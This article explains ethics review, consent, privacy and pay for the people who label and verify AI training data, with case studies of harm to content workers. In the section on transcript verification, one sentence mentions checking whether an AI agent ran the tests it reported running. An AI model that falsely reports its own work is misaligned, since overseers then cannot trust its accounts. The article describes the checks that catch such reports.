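# Ethics review and fair pay for annotators and transcript verifiers in AI dataset creation

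## Annotators, transcript verifiers and the bodies that review research

Annotators label, rate, write or correct the data that developers use to train and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some are students or salaried staff. Many are crowdworkers, who pick up small tasks on an online platform, and others work through vendors, companies that recruit and manage annotators for a client. Anyone who commissions this work must determine whether an ethics committee needs to review the project before it starts and how much the annotators should earn. Lawmakers wrote the rules on ethics review for patients and experimental volunteers, and the rules on pay mostly for employees, but annotators often don't fit well into any of these groups.

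### Four kinds of data enrichment

The industry calls this work data enrichment. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, used the term in *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021) for any curation of machine-learning data that requires human judgment. The usual division of the work into labelling, evaluation and production comes from Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021). *Beyond Fair Pay* sorted the tasks in 703 papers that had used crowdworkers, all from leading conferences on natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language).

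Labelling means attaching a description to data that already exists. For example, an annotator reads a tweet and marks it as sarcastic or sincere. Some labels are matters of fact, such as which word in a sentence is the verb. Others, such as sarcasm, can depend on the annotator's background, opinions or mood. Labelling made up 34% of the tasks in the survey.

Evaluating means scoring something against set criteria, as when an annotator grades a chatbot's answer for fluency. This was the largest group, at 43%. In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) applied the same scheme to AI research in general. They noted that evaluation is important for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's outputs to train it.

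The remaining 23% was production, in which the annotator makes new data, for instance by writing ten questions that a given paragraph answers. One paper in ten combined two or more kinds of task, typically with one group of workers writing the training data and another grading the trained model's output.

Verifying is the fourth kind. A verifier decides whether an existing answer, given by another person or a program, is right. For example, a program labels a photograph as showing a stop sign, with low confidence, and a person confirms or corrects the label. Shmueli and colleagues gave verifying no category of its own and used "check" as one of their verbs for labelling. The Partnership on AI puts it under "human review", alongside content moderation. Verifying is worth separating from labelling because an existing answer can change both how long the task takes and which mistakes go uncorrected.

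### Two meanings of transcript verification

In the older sense, a transcript is a written record of speech, and the verifier listens to the audio and corrects errors in the text that a speech-recognition program produced. In the newer sense, it is a log of a model's conversation or, where the model works as an agent with software tools, of its actions. The verifier checks this log against a grading rule, for example to see whether the assistant refused a request that the rule required it to refuse, or whether the agent ran the tests that it reported running.

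The two jobs share a name but are very different. Shmueli and colleagues classify transcription as objective labelling, since the right answer does not depend on the worker, and dialogue scoring as evaluation, where the scores may reflect the worker's own interpretation, values or beliefs. People who disagree about a spoken word can replay the recording, but if they disagree about whether an answer was "helpful", they can only reread the rule, which may itself be at fault.

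One example of the older kind, used again at each later stage, is a team that has 50 hours of recorded speech with machine-made transcripts and hires ten verifiers in two countries to correct them. If the team divides the recordings evenly, each verifier gets five hours of audio, which takes five hours of work to play once at normal speed. Pausing, rewinding and typing take more time, and the team does not know how much until it runs a trial. The people on the recordings have privacy interests that the team must also protect, but they are a different group from the verifiers and raise different questions.

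### From the developer to the worker

The team could reach its ten verifiers by any of the routes in the table, which follows the Partnership on AI's account. Clients often combine them. (The Partnership on AI also lists automated labelling, which usually supplements human work.)

| Route | Who sets the price | Who knows the worker |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | The team, as employer or as the contractor's direct client | The team |
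| Vendor | The team and the vendor agree a fee; the vendor usually decides the wage | The vendor. The team may not know whether the verifiers are employees, subcontractors or crowdworkers |
| Platform | Often the team, per task, sometimes with the platform's advice or through workers' bids | The platform. The team may not know which country a worker lives in |

If the team pays a vendor a flat fee for all 50 hours, it cannot work out a verifier's hourly pay from the invoice, which shows neither how much of the fee the vendor passes on nor how long the corrections take. The team also cannot be sure that the vendor does the work itself. The Partnership on AI names unauthorised subcontracting as a concern with both vendors and platforms.

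Pay can pass through several companies before it reaches a worker. For *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed Egyptians who do data tasks online and found that most had used UHRS, a Microsoft platform. Workers must join UHRS through an outside vendor such as Clickworker, Appen or OneForma, which handles their registration, payment and support. One respondent said the money went from UHRS to Clickworker, which held it for 39 days, then to PayPal, and then to the worker's card at the start of the following month. To find out when that worker was paid, a Microsoft engineer would have had to ask at least two other companies.

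In the Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing Across the Data Supply Line*, an AI developer who wanted to care about the supply chain complained that "there is no transparency in data labeling", while vendors wished that buyers had more realistic expectations when they set prices and terms. These remarks come from interested parties, and nobody has counted how common such views are. But they fit together, because much of the power over price lies with a client who does not see the work.

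The vendor makes other decisions that shape the job. Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on their labour standards, gave the vendor Appen 4 out of 10 in its 2025 report and listed 15 changes that Appen had made after the two began talking. Appen standardised how it asks for workers' consent so that they would better understand the risks of a task. It also expanded access to therapy for content moderators, improved its appeals procedure and stopped using a form of screen monitoring. A university researcher would expect an ethics committee to take an interest in at least the consent process, but here Appen decided it for all of its clients' projects at once.

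### What an IRB is, and why such boards exist

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that examines research on people before it begins and can stop it. Many countries call it a research ethics committee. According to Hawkins and Mittelstadt, more than 80 countries have a similar process.

Research review boards exist because researchers abused the people they studied when there were no such boards. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, set out during the trials after the Second World War, provided standards for judging the physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In the United States, the decisive case was the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972, as Shmueli and colleagues recount, researchers followed 399 poor Black men with latent syphilis whom they had recruited with a false promise of free healthcare. They left the men untreated, even after an effective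 treatment became available, to observe how the disease progressed.

Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which created a national commission to identify principles for research on people. The commission began its main deliberations at the Belmont Conference Center in 1976, and its conclusions, published at the end of the decade, became known as the Belmont Report. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the full text in *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission settled on three principles.

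**Respect for persons** means that people should decide for themselves whether to take part, and that those less able to decide need protection. In practice this requires informed consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. If some of the 50 hours are calls to an emergency line, the verifiers should learn that before they accept the work, in a language they read easily, and be free to stop.

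**Beneficence** requires researchers to avoid doing harm, to maximise possible benefits and to minimise possible harms. The commission meant this as an obligation, not as kindness. For the verifiers, the likely harms are distress at what they hear and exposure of their personal details. The benefit, a better speech recogniser, goes mostly to other people.

**Justice** requires that the burdens and benefits of research be shared fairly. The commission recalled that in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor patients on public wards served as research subjects while the improved treatments went mainly to private patients. It wanted researchers to check whether they were choosing people for reasons connected with the research or because those people were easy to recruit and manipulate. A team has a research reason to hire in a second country if the recordings are in that country's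 dialect, but it would fail this check if it hired there only because people are in no position to refuse.

HHS still treats these principles as the basis of its regulations on research with people. The main regulation is the Common Rule, codified as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) at 45 CFR 46. It requires an IRB to have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including at least one from outside the sciences and at least one with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can approve a project, require changes or reject it, and it can suspend research that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a project that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected.

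Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. It must also find that they will choose subjects equitably, seek informed consent and, where appropriate, protect privacy. Low-risk studies can be exempt from the full procedure. HHS is considering wider exemptions, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*.

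Critics find review boards too bureaucratic for low-risk social science. Shmueli and colleagues concede that the boards' effectiveness is hard to assess, but note that glaring ethical lapses have been rare since 1974. That is some evidence in the boards' favour, but researchers' attitudes changed over the same years, and no one can tell from the record alone how much each contributed.

None of the approval criteria in the Common Rule sets a wage. The Belmont Report warns that an excessive reward might tempt people into risks they would otherwise refuse, but it sets no minimum payment. This makes sense for a volunteer who gives up an afternoon for an experiment, but it is much less help to someone who corrects transcripts for a living, whose usual problem is low pay.

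### Ethics review and labour law

Fair pay is a matter of labour law, which mostly protects employees. The Common Rule separately protects human subjects, roughly the living individuals about whom a researcher obtains and uses information. It applies only to research that a US federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, but Shmueli and colleagues report that nearly all American universities extend it to their other research. Annotators who do similar work can therefore have either protection, both or neither.

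If a university hires ten transcript verifiers as employees, they have whatever rights employees have where they live. The university may still decide that no ethics review is necessary, because it is studying speech recognition and not the verifiers. If it instead recruits ten people through a platform to study how tiredness affects their accuracy, they are plainly human subjects, and an ethics board will want to know about consent and risk. But platforms typically treat their workers as independent contractors, so the minimum wage may not apply to them.

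Finally, suppose a privately funded start-up hires ten verifiers through the same platform to correct the same transcripts. The Common Rule does not apply because no federal agency is involved, and the verifiers are again contractors, so they have neither protection. Hawkins and Mittelstadt describe crowdworkers as often lacking the protection of an employment contract, and Raymond and colleagues write that microtask work typically lacks labour and social protections. The verifiers can still rely on contract law, any applicable privacy law and the platform's terms. Beyond that, they depend on what the start-up chooses to do. Some companies run their own ethics committees, though the Common Rule does not require this of a privately funded company.

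Shmueli and colleagues go further and treat all industry research as outside the rule. The Code of Federal Regulations does not fully support this, because coverage depends on federal involvement, not on the employer. A company that takes a federal research grant can come under the rule.

The Common Rule leaves in force foreign laws that give research subjects additional protection, so a project that needs no review in the United States may still need it in the second country, where some of the verifiers live. Employment status also varies by country. Before it hires anyone, the team therefore has to check up to four sets of rules, one on research ethics and one on labour in each country.

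## Deciding whether a project needs ethics review

Under the US rules on research ethics, the team with the 50 hours of recordings can work through five questions in order.

1. Does the Common Rule, or the institution's own policy, cover the project?
2. Is the project research?
3. Are the annotators human subjects, meaning that the team obtains information about them?
4. If they are, is the work exempt?
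5. Who may decide that it is exempt?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the Common Rule does not require review of how the team treats its annotators. Most of the disagreement is about whether annotators are human subjects.

### Is the project covered, and is it research?

The Common Rule applies project by project, so a company with a federal grant for one project does not automatically have to follow it for its other projects. Federal involvement brings a project under the rule even if the work takes place outside the United States. For federally supported research that is not exempt, the institution must promise in writing to comply and certify IRB approval before the study starts. Most American universities extend the rule to all their research, so they rarely need to ask whether it covers a particular project.

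The Code of Federal Regulations defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition depends on the project's purpose. If a team only wants to improve one client's dictation software, it may be doing product development. If it wants to learn how speech recognisers cope with a dialect, it is doing research, even if the results are never published.

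Shmueli and colleagues found different advice in teaching slides from Carnegie Mellon University. Students learned that paid labelling needs no IRB approval, but that they should consider asking for it because they might want to discuss the results in a paper. The federal definition does not include publication, and a team rarely knows at the outset whether a journal will accept its paper. Coursework is a common exception, and universities differ on what happens if a student later wants to use the data for research. The University of Michigan lets the student apply for permission afterwards. Winthrop University does not grant approval retroactively, so the student may have to collect the data again.

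### Who counts as a human subject

Under 45 CFR 46.102(e)(1), a human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator (whether professional or student) conducting research" obtains information in either of two ways. What may be called the interaction clause applies when the investigator gets the information "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and then "uses, studies, or analyzes" it. The identifiability clause applies when the investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information", with or without contact.

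Interaction includes any communication between investigator and subject, so posting a task on a platform and receiving the answers is enough. Intervention means a physical procedure, such as drawing blood, or a change that researchers make to a person's surroundings for the research. Giving half of the verifiers a tool that highlights doubtful words, to see whether they work faster, would be an intervention. The regulation does not define "use". Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, treat it as the broadest of the three verbs. In their reading, a team that trains a model on workers' labels is using those labels, even if it never studies them.

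Without the words "about whom", the definition would cover almost any annotator, since the team communicates with annotators and uses what they send back.

The identifiability clause may also cover worker IDs. Information is private if, for example, people gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be made public. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is. Shmueli and colleagues argue that a worker ID on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork platform, meets both conditions because it is a permanent 14-character code linked to an account that holds the worker's name, email address and bank details. In their view, a researcher who obtains these IDs needs at least an initial review. They suggest storing substitute codes that nobody can trace back to the originals.

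Read literally, the clause would also cover payroll records, since every laboratory holds its research assistants' bank details. A sensible reading would limit it to information used in the research, but the regulation does not state that limit, so a careful team keeps payment records separate from research data.

### About the worker, or only from the worker

Kaushik and colleagues base their account on the difference between information about a person and information that merely comes from a person. In a drug trial, a blood pressure reading is about the patient. When an annotator marks the verb in a sentence, the label comes from the annotator but is about the sentence.

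Some studies of crowdworkers are clearly about the workers. In an earlier experiment, Kaushik and other colleagues paid one group 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage. A second group wrote questions about the same passages at the same rate, plus another 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The researchers compared the questions to learn how each arrangement affected the workers' behaviour. In another study, Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea asked workers to write seven truths and seven lies each, recorded their age and gender, and looked for differences in how people deceive. By contrast, Hovy and colleagues hired workers to tag parts of speech and trained a model on the tags, and they could learn nothing in particular about the workers from the model's performance.

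IRBs define human subjects research differently. Under Whittier College's policy, interviews about "things, products, or policies", such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may fall outside the definition. According to University of Washington guidance quoted by Shmueli and colleagues, asking people what they think about something, or how they do it, usually does concern the people themselves, and only factual questions unrelated to the person do not. Loyola University does not use this distinction. It counts a project as human subjects research if the data will be presented or published and the methods involve interaction through interviews, assessments, surveys or observation. This is broader than the federal text on interaction but narrower on publication, which the federal text does not require.

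The choice between these policies matters a good deal for AI projects. Neither Whittier nor Washington would be likely to consider a verifier a human subject for correcting a misheard word, since the verifier is reporting a fact. Grading whether a chatbot's answer was "helpful" means reporting an opinion, which would probably make the verifier a human subject at Washington but perhaps not at Whittier. Evaluation, which often calls for such opinions, was the largest category in Shmueli and colleagues' survey.

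Their case for a broader reading is that annotators reveal information about themselves even when nobody asks for it or sets out to study them. Their decisions about what counts as hate speech can indicate their politics. Their emotion labels may reflect their mood, and the questions they write can point to their interests and cultural background. Researchers can also see how long each Mechanical Turk worker spent on each task, and some use these times.

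Shmueli and colleagues call the question of whether crowdworkers are human subjects "a gray area" and warn that a blanket rule could discourage university researchers, who would face a hurdle that their competitors in industry do not. Kaushik and colleagues overstate this position when they describe it as a proposal to treat all crowdworkers as human subjects.

### Does the symmetry argument hold?

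Kaushik and colleagues defend the narrower reading by pointing out that researchers often do small annotation jobs themselves. Zaidan and colleagues, for instance, marked the passages in a text that justify its label, and DeYoung and colleagues later recruited crowdworkers for the same kind of work. Kaushik and colleagues argue that if the classification of a task depends on the task and not on who performs it, either both groups of annotators were subjects or both were part of the research team.

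The second half of the argument is meant to show that both were part of the team. A researcher who labels her own data is helping to build an instrument that the study needs, not experimenting on herself. If producing useful information for a study were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one, including the biologist who hands a colleague a set of measurements. Kaushik and colleagues call this consequence absurd.

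Kaushik and colleagues argue that prior agreements change what a worker is entitled to, but not whether a task counts as work or research. They anticipate the objection that researchers have protections that crowdworkers lack. A researcher typically has a contract, knows what the study is for, can object at a meeting and may be named on the paper. Labour law already treats employees and contractors differently, even when they do identical work.

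That answer is correct as a reading of the regulation, because the definition of a human subject depends on information and does not mention bargaining power. But it does not show that crowdworkers are adequately protected. Perhaps nobody worries about the researcher who labels her own data because she is well placed to look after herself. Kaushik and colleagues would protect crowdworkers through employment and workplace safety rules instead, but many of those rules do not cover independent contractors on a platform. They give a good reason to think that an IRB is the wrong body to protect crowdworkers, but they cannot point to another body that already does.

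The symmetry also depends on whether one person's answer can replace another's. If the team leader corrects a misheard place name, she and the verifier should type the same word. But if 200 people rate whether a joke is offensive, she cannot answer for them, because the team wants to know how the answers vary, and the ratings are then also data about the raters.

The narrower reading is better for factual work such as correcting transcripts, because Loyola's test makes the words "about whom" redundant. For work that collects opinions, the answer is unclear, so the team should ask its review board.

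### Exemption, and who may grant it

If the annotators are human subjects, the work may still be exempt. The exemption most likely to fit is either the one for surveys, interviews and educational tests or the one for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance, such as having people solve puzzles under different noise conditions. A benign intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think the subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation sets no maximum number of hours, so someone would have to judge whether several days of correcting transcripts is "brief".

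Both exemptions carry a further condition, which the team can meet in any one of three ways:

- It records the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects.
- Disclosure of the answers would not reasonably expose the subjects to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- The records do identify people, but an IRB carries out a limited review of the arrangements for privacy and confidentiality.

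Shmueli and colleagues expect the vast majority of crowdsourced language tasks to qualify for an exemption, so in most cases the dispute over status is about whether the team must fill in a form and wait. The wait at Ohio State University is typically about three weeks, according to its *Exempt Research* page. The university does not exempt research that mixes exempt and non-exempt activities, so one task too risky for exemption can mean the board must review the whole project.

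According to HHS's *Exempt Research Determination*, federal regulations do not specify who decides whether a project is exempt, or even that it must be someone other than the investigator. Shmueli and colleagues and Kaushik and colleagues both write that only an IRB can declare a project exempt, which is good practical advice at many universities but not a federal requirement. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) recommends against letting investigators decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest. It accepts that an institution might let a researcher complete a yes-or-no checklist, file it and begin at once, as long as the procedure produces correct answers. HHS wrote this guidance for an earlier version of the rule, but the current section on exemptions also names no decision-maker, except where it calls for limited IRB review.

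The institution's policy therefore determines who can exempt a project. The University of Oregon's research compliance office issues exemptions, in line with OHRP's advice, according to the university's *Exempt Review Changes* page. Researchers may exempt their own projects only if their institution allows it, and HHS makes the final decision on whether research it conducts or supports is exempt.

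### How a project can escape review by splitting in two

Kaushik and colleagues also identify a loophole that sometimes lets researchers avoid oversight by splitting a study in two, although nothing changes for the participants.

Their example begins with teams that collect large datasets for others to use. Williams and colleagues hired crowdworkers to help build a dataset for testing whether a model can tell when one sentence follows from another. They trained a model on it and released the data with an anonymous code for each worker. Since they used only information from the workers, they may not have needed IRB review. Geva and colleagues later used datasets of this kind to study the workers. They tested whether models trained on one group's writing performed well on another group's, and trained a model to predict which worker had written a given text. They had no contact with the workers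 and no identifiable information, so they may not have needed review either. If one team had done both, it would have had to go to an IRB.

Nobody in this arrangement reviews the original contact with the workers, including what the researchers told them, what they asked them to do and whether the workers could refuse. Removing names afterwards protects workers from exposure, but it cannot correct how the researchers treated them. Medical records are different because the doctor who collected them was already bound by professional duties.

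The loophole may be narrower than this account suggests. If Shmueli and colleagues are right that obtaining a platform's worker IDs is enough to require an initial review, many of the original teams should have contacted an IRB before replacing the IDs with codes.

Kaushik and colleagues propose closing the gap by adding "releases" to the interaction clause, so that it would cover an investigator who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" the information. Under their proposal, a team would need approval if it planned to release data that others could use to ask questions about the workers, even with the names removed. Later users of the anonymous data would not need review unless they tried to re-identify people.

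The amendment would have the strong advantage of putting the duty on the only team that deals with the workers. Its weakness is that it could cover a great many projects. Geva and colleagues' results suggest that text can carry traces of whoever wrote it, so others could use many public datasets to study the people who made them. Most of these projects would probably be exempt, but somebody would have to confirm each exemption.

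The amendment would also miss a team that keeps its data private. Under one protocol, such a team could collect information from and about workers but analyse only what is from them. It could then anonymise everything and analyse the workers under a second protocol. Kaushik and colleagues propose that an IRB review related studies as a portfolio, an idea they take from drug development. The IRB would consider all the questions the researchers might ask of the data. Machine learning researchers often think of their questions after they have the data, so they and the board would need to agree in advance on which new questions would require a fresh submission. A university could adopt portfolio review now because, unlike the amendment, it needs no change in the law.

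### Four versions of the transcript project

Suppose the team works at an American university that applies the Common Rule to all its research, and the team hires its ten verifiers directly.

In the simplest case, the verifiers correct the transcripts and the team trains a speech recogniser on the result. The corrections are about the recordings, so under the narrower reading the verifiers are not subjects, though a board with a policy like Loyola's might disagree. Checking each verifier's accuracy to give feedback or assign work does not change this, because managing quality is not meant to produce generalisable knowledge. Even if the verifiers are not subjects, the project may need review because of the speakers, who are human subjects under the identifiability clause if the recordings are private and the team can readily tell who is talking.

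Now suppose the team publishes the verifiers' error rates by level of education. The verifiers are then human subjects, because the finding is about them. The study could well be exempt, but there are only ten verifiers. If only one of them has a doctorate, the error rate for people with doctorates is that person's own, and a poor result could harm their chances of further work. The team would then struggle to show that the records identify nobody or that disclosure would do no damage, and would probably need the limited IRB review. It should also settle this before the work begins, since the exemption for benign interventions applies only to people who agree beforehand.

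In another version, the team does no analysis of the verifiers but releases each one's country, gender and education under a code. This case falls into the loophole because the team has obtained information about the verifiers, but it is unclear whether releasing that information counts as using it. Two countries, two genders and three levels of education make 12 combinations for ten people, so several verifiers are likely to be the only person in their combination, and a colleague could recognise them despite the codes. While the team keeps a list that matches codes to names, the information is also identifiable to the team, so the identifiability clause applies too. The team should go to the IRB before it collects the demographics.

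Finally, the team might ask the verifiers to write abusive messages so that it can train a model to detect threats. Xu and colleagues similarly had crowdworkers provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The workers write the messages themselves and describe nobody in particular, so under the narrower reading they may not be subjects, and no review is necessary. If the team also records and analyses which workers write which kinds of abuse, the workers become subjects. The team then cannot easily use the exemption for benign interventions, because it has good reason to expect that some workers will find the task offensive. The same task can therefore require IRB review or none, depending on whether the team analyses the workers' behaviour, but the risk to workers is the same either way. This makes it the clearest case for asking a board's opinion even when the rule does not require it.

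### When collecting demographics changes the answer

A project can also become human-subjects research partway through. Suppose a team asks five annotators to grade each chatbot conversation and keeps the majority verdict. It treats disagreement as noise, and its results are about the chatbot. Then someone notices that older and younger annotators seem to disagree about rudeness, so the team asks the annotators their age and gender and tests whether the groups differ. The annotators are now human subjects because the team is studying them, even though the grading task has not changed.

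A project usually starts to need ethics review when the team plans to analyse people, but this can happen earlier. If questionnaire answers are attached to names or worker IDs, the team has already obtained identifiable private information. Kaushik and colleagues advise researchers to ask their IRB at the start which changes would require a new submission. A team that thinks it might want to study disagreement between annotators should describe that analysis in its first application, because some boards will not approve it after the data have been collected.

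### Other countries

Shmueli and colleagues report that many countries modelled their regulations on the American ones, and they describe the US rule as a de facto standard in academic settings in India, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. Countries still differ in how they frame and enforce their policies, and not all of them rely on the word "about".

Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement applies at institutions that receive money from the country's three federal research agencies. It defines participants as people whose data, or whose responses to a researcher, are relevant to answering the research question. It excludes people who supply information about their organisation in the ordinary course of their jobs. A Canadian board would probably reach the same result as Kaushik and colleagues for a verifier who corrects a place name, because the verifier's identity doesn't affect the research question.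 Someone who rates which of two chatbots is more pleasant looks much more like a participant, because the rating is part of the answer.

Australia's National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research covers research conducted with or about people. The word "with" makes it harder to exclude annotators on the grounds that the data are about something else. A team could still use the symmetry argument that its verifiers are staff, but it would have to persuade the local committee.

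Foreign protections still apply, so the team may need a decision in each country where its verifiers live. For covered research abroad, the head of a US agency may accept the foreign procedures instead of the American ones if they protect people at least as well.

### What binds a private company

A company that takes federal money for a study has the same duties as a university. It can rely on an outside IRB instead of creating its own if the two organisations document who is responsible for what.

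A company may still face other rules without federal involvement. The Common Rule does not displace state laws that give research subjects more protection, and Maryland applies the federal requirements to all research on human subjects in the state, whoever pays for it. If the company works with a university, the university's own policy will usually apply too. Hawkins and Mittelstadt note that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, has a code of ethics for work submitted to it that mentions annotators as an example of human subjects and tells researchers to assess and report whether they need ethical approval. This applies to company researchers too, although the conference can only refuse a paper. Where none of these rules applies, the company is bound only by general law and its own commitments.

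### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The definition of a human subject did not change in 2025 or early 2026. *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (Congressional Research Service, April 2026) still describes the version of the rule that institutions have had to follow since January 2019. The report lists as an open question whether the rule adequately protects people whose identifiable private information is used to develop AI. That question mostly concerns people whose existing records researchers reuse, such as patients, and not the annotators who label those records.

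In June 2026 HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer, a programme to speed up clinical trials. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026) that it consists mostly of proposals, draft guidance and voluntary pilots. One part would require a single IRB for certain studies that run at several sites. This could affect a medical AI trial, but it would not settle whether an annotator is a subject. Further changes may follow, as PRIM&R, a professional association for research oversight staff, scheduled one of its *Federal Public Policy Briefings* for September 2026 on proposals to reform the IRB system.

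Two developments could affect the release of worker data. In December 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked for comments on which data about research participants should be available only under controlled access (NIH, 2025). If it adopts such a policy, a team it funds might be unable to post a table of annotators' demographics openly. The Common Rule also requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, and the Congressional Research Service reports concern that AI is making it easier to re-identify people. The agencies can change their interpretation through guidance, without amending the rule. If they decided that a worker code with a few demographic details was identifiable, many projects that now escape review would come under the rule.

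## What the review should check before work starts

Universities designed most IRB forms for experiments and surveys, so a form may have no box for screen monitoring or a vendor's complaints desk. The team should cover these anyway. If no IRB has authority over the project, a colleague who does not work on it but can delay it should review the same six items: consent, harmful material, privacy, the right to stop, complaints and later uses of the data.

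### Consent

The Common Rule requires researchers to tell subjects the purpose of a study, how long it will take, what they will do, the foreseeable risks, how the team will protect their records and whom to contact. Researchers must also tell them that taking part is voluntary. A good consent form for annotators also names the client and describes what the finished system will do and the worst material in the data.

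Clients may want to stay anonymous to protect their product plans, but workers may care who the client is. Scale AI, which runs the annotation platform Outlier, has Meta and OpenAI as clients. It also has an agreement with the US Department of War worth up to $500 million (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Some people who are willing to grade a chatbot would refuse to work for an army. If the client insists on secrecy, the team can still disclose the industry and the use, such as speech recognition for police call centres.

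Content notices often fail because they describe the typical item but not the worst one. A doctoral student told The Guardian that Outlier had promised a project without nudity or gore, but that the tasks then included a transcript of pornographic audio.

The team can avoid this by sampling its own data. Fifty hours of recordings make 18,000 ten-second clips. If the team plays 100 at random and hears nothing distressing, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the sample size. That would mean 540 distressing clips, or 54 for each of the ten verifiers. The team should draw its sample from many different calls, because distressing clips tend to come from the same few. If workers later report material that the notice ruled out, or several leave within the first hour, the notice was probably wrong.

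It is harder to tell whether consent is free when someone needs the money. The German development agency GIZ (2026) describes data work as concentrated in countries with high youth unemployment and weak legal safeguards. The Common Rule requires a board to see extra safeguards for vulnerable groups, including economically disadvantaged people. Shmueli and colleagues point out that projects recruiting on Amazon Mechanical Turk are likely to include people from this group.

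Assuming that poor people cannot really consent would rule out nearly all paid work for them, including work they are glad to have. A reviewer can do more good by making it easier to refuse, for example by offering other work at the same rate to anyone who turns down the difficult recordings. Boards also worry that high pay might tempt people to take risks. The reviewer should ask whether the task would be acceptable for someone with no real alternative. If it would not be, signed consent is not enough to justify it.

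### Psychological harm

Under the Common Rule, a study poses minimal risk if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. Shmueli and colleagues argue that exposure to sensitive content can exceed this threshold. They consider labelling and evaluation generally riskier than writing, because an annotator may have to categorise or transcribe violent material repeatedly.

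Even ordinary news can be hard on annotators. Around 2000, the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language data for research, arranged stress-relieving activities for people annotating news broadcasts. The annotators had reported feeling overwhelmed and intensely irritated, and having nightmares about the task.

Most of the numbers come from content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024), in *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, surveyed just over 200 of them with standard questionnaires. More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing content more often reported more distress and more secondary trauma (symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering). A single survey cannot prove that the content caused the distress, and it misses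 moderators who had already quit.

The worst results come from a lawsuit in Kenya. The psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya assessed 144 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and Sama, the outsourcing company that had employed them. In reports that reached the court in December 2024, he diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in all 144 and rated the symptoms severe or extremely severe in 81%. Most had left the job at least a year earlier, so the illness can last. But a team cannot use these figures to estimate how many of its own annotators would fall ill, because people with bad symptoms have more reason to sue and Kanyanya had no comparison group.

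Annotators have described similar symptoms. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan, says he developed insomnia and PTSD. He spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job as the human behind sex chatbots. This is one person's account, and he did both jobs during the same period.

None of these people had a job much like that of ten verifiers who occasionally hear an upsetting call. The evidence supports concern about heavy daily exposure, but it gives no reliable rate of harm for light exposure.

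### Sama's work for OpenAI

The best-known case of harm to annotators dates from 2021 and 2022. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*, reported that OpenAI had sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture. Sama's staff in Kenya labelled them so that OpenAI could train a filter for toxic content. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. They were entitled to see counsellors, but said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive. Sama disputed parts of this account and said individual and group therapy was available.

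Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after a pilot that collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Some of the images were illegal in the United States, which OpenAI blamed on a miscommunication. In January 2023 Sama announced it would stop all work with sensitive content, and later that year several of the workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate. Sama was still operating in Nairobi when Koebler visited in early 2026. By then, Asia had become secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better mental health services and against harsh non-disclosure agreements.

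An IRB reading this project's paperwork would have seen that it included counselling, but would not have learned that workers could seldom use it unless someone asked them.

### Do the usual safeguards work?

Content warnings help people decide whether to take a job. However, Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined 12 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* and found that warnings did not reduce distress at the material that followed and made people more anxious beforehand. The participants were not professional annotators, but a team should still treat a warning as part of consent and not count it as protection.

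Changing how images look has better support. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) measured reviewers' moods before and after altering the images in a live review operation at Google. Showing images in grey significantly reduced the emotional impact, while a full blur made the job difficult. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) let people uncover only as much of a blurred image as they needed, which reduced the emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate. Both studies measured short-term feelings, not illness, and neither method works on sound. For audio, the closest equivalent may be to show the machine's transcript first, so the verifier knows what is coming and can turn the volume down or skip the clip, but this is a guess.

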